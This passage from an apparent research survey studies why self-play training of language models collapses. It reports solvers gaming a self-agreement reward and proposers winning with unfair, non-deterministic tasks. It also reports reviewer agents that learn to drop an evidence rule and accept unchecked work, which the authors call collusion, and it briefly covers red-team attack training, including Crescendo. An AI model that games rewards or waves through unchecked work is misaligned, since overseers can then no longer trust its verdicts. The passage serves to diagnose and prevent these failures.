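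Opposite rewards would remove the verifier's incentive to approve everything. But if its verdict still set the rewards, the verifier would do best by *rejecting* everything, because it would gain whatever the generator lost. A zero-sum contest therefore needs something outside it to determine which role is right. The labelled examples partly serve this purpose in Soft-SVeRL. Opposite rewards also wouldn't help when the verifier mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one.

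### Whether unfiltered tasks cause the collapse

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) offers the rival explanation that self-play collapses mainly because bad tasks enter the training data. In its experiments, a proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a solver predicts what the program will print. The solver is the generator, and the proposer acts like a critic because it gets more reward when the solver fails. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model plays both roles.

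They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earns reward for matching the program's real output. A self-agreeing solver answers each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 that match it.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's accuracy. A grounded proposer's reward uses the program's real output to measure accuracy, and an ungrounded proposer's reward uses the output that the proposer itself claims.
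- **The filter.** When it is on, only programs that run successfully and print the same output twice can enter the training data.

A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's final accuracy in percent. Its initial accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Proposer | Solver | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
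|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
| Grounded | Self-agreeing | On | 67 | 63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreeing | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Self-agreeing | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreeing | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

When both roles are grounded, the game is effectively zero-sum. If the solver gets 30% of its answers to a task right, it averages a reward of 0.3 and the proposer gets 0.7. The rewards always total 1, and subtracting a constant to make them total 0 wouldn't change either role's incentives. But opposite rewards aren't enough to keep training useful, since the same rewards led to 71% accuracy with the filter and 0.2% without it.

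The failures without the filter had different causes. With a grounded solver, the Python proposer began to write programs whose output can change from one run to the next, so no answer was reliably correct. This is close to the opposite of accommodation, because the proposer won by setting unfair tasks. A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its self-agreement reward was nearly perfect while its true accuracy was close to zero.

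Self-agreement resembles self-approval, and a more informed opponent didn't prevent it. In Python, the self-agreeing solver collapsed sooner when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver to agree with itself. In the artificial language, however, the run with a grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (38%) than the run without one (18%).

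Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter, rather than the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Their Python results support this, but their results in the artificial language are more mixed. Without the filter, grounded solvers in that language stayed near their starting accuracy, while self-agreeing solvers fell well below theirs. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself rules out ambiguous outputs, as the filter otherwise would. Even so, when the tasks were unambiguous, stability still depended on the solver's reward.

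Filtering also can't explain the collapse in *Soft-SVeRL*. Dash and colleagues trained on a fixed set of about 56,000 existing prompts, so no proposer could fill the data with bad tasks.

These experiments don't show how much weight sharing contributes, because one model played both roles in every run. But the three filtered runs did well with shared weights, which is further evidence that sharing doesn't make collapse inevitable.

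### Feedback that teaches reviewers to stop checking

Reviewers can become lenient even when every piece of feedback is accurate and no weights change. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each solve a task and then review the other's work, over ten rounds. Both agents are copies of the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and remember earlier rounds. A reviewer may accept work only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did it. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and messages can carry only about 1,000, so the reviewer should always reject.

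The reviewer's feedback depends on whether its verdict matched the correctness of the work, not on this rule. The agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so a reviewer that follows the rule is usually marked wrong. Each correct verdict is worth 10 points, so always accepting earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict and always rejecting earns 1.3.

Neither agent accepted without the log in the first round. By the sixth, every agent had done so at least once, and both agents accepted in 65% of all rounds. They usually persuaded themselves to accept in their private notes. After hearing that a rejection was wrong, an agent wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next round.

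Luo and colleagues call this collusion. Mutual acceptance tends to raise the agents' joint reward, but it doesn't require coordination, because each agent gets the points for its verdict whatever the other decides. They also paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The table shows how often each reviewer accepted work without the complete log.

| Reviewer | Agent under review | Accepted without the log (%) |
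|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5 |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0 |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5 |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5 |

The untrained reviewer was almost as lenient towards an agent that rarely accepted its work in return, so the feedback, rather than an understanding between the two agents, seems to have caused the leniency.

A penalty for accepting incorrect work would have to be very large to prevent this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, with an extra penalty of $\lambda$ for accepting incorrect work. If a share $p$ of the work is correct, accepting without evidence still pays more on average unless

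$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must be at least about 11 when $p$ is 0.87 and 36 when $p$ is 0.95. More reliable workers therefore make it harder to keep the reviewer careful.

The training method in *PROVE* instead bases the reward for a verdict on whether the log has arrived. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work turns out to be correct. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. After 12 updates, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the logs fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. When longer messages allowed the full log to arrive, the trained reviewer still accepted 92% of the time.

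*PROVE* also shows update coupling in agents that use the same trainable weights to solve tasks and review them. When Luo and colleagues trained only the reviewing side for four updates, the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% when both sides were trained. The roles weren't opponents here, though, and in ordinary self-play each role has its own reward to counteract such damage.

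Opposite rewards wouldn't prevent this kind of leniency. Suppose a critic gains 1 for objecting to a wrong answer, loses 1 for objecting to a right one and gets 0 for staying silent, and the generator gets the opposite reward. If 87% of answers are right and the critic can't check them, it loses 0.74 on average each time it objects. It will learn to stay silent, and the 13% of answers that are wrong will go unchallenged. The critic accommodates the generator even though the game is strictly zero-sum, and the same would happen if they were two separate networks.

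### Telling the causes apart

A steady or rising reward is consistent with all of these problems, so researchers need other measurements to tell which one they have.

| Cause | Sign | Useful test | Would separate weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update coupling | One role weakens while the self-play score looks normal | Test each role against frozen opponents | Yes |
| Refusing everything | Refusals rise on harmless requests too | Measure helpfulness separately | No |
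| Common reward | The sum of the two roles' rewards rises | Record the contest and common parts separately | No |
| Self-approval | Approvals rise while real performance falls | Compare verdicts with outside labels | Only if nothing rewards the verifier for approving |
| Bad tasks | The solver can't learn tasks that look valid | Run each task more than once | No |
| Feedback on outcomes alone | Acceptances without evidence rise | Record what evidence the reviewer had | No |

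Training measurements can reveal trouble before test scores do. Pu and colleagues let some failed programs through the filter in runs with a self-agreeing solver. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test tasks barely changed. When 40% got through, test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

A drop in the variety of attacks is harder to interpret. La Malfa and colleagues found that, at all three model sizes, Self-RedTeam's attacks repeated each other's wording more than attacks from separate adapters did, but were not consistently more similar in meaning. In *Reflections and Fragments*, attackers from three model families became more similar in style during training, although each had its own adapter and the families share no weights. So attackers can converge simply because the same tactics work for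 all of them.

A proposer can also run out of new problems. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest runs, less than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data and the solver stopped improving. They attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to find new problems at the right difficulty.

Frozen opponents provide the most direct test of update coupling. But a saved copy from the same run may behave like the opponent the defender trained against, so researchers should also test new kinds of attack. La Malfa and colleagues did this with Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Training more than halved the success rate of the kind of attack the Qwen defender practised on, but only reduced Crescendo's from 28% to 27%. Against the Gemma defender, Crescendo's success rate fell from 73% to 61%. Both defenders had their own adapters, so a defender can become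 too specialised in its training opponent without any update coupling.
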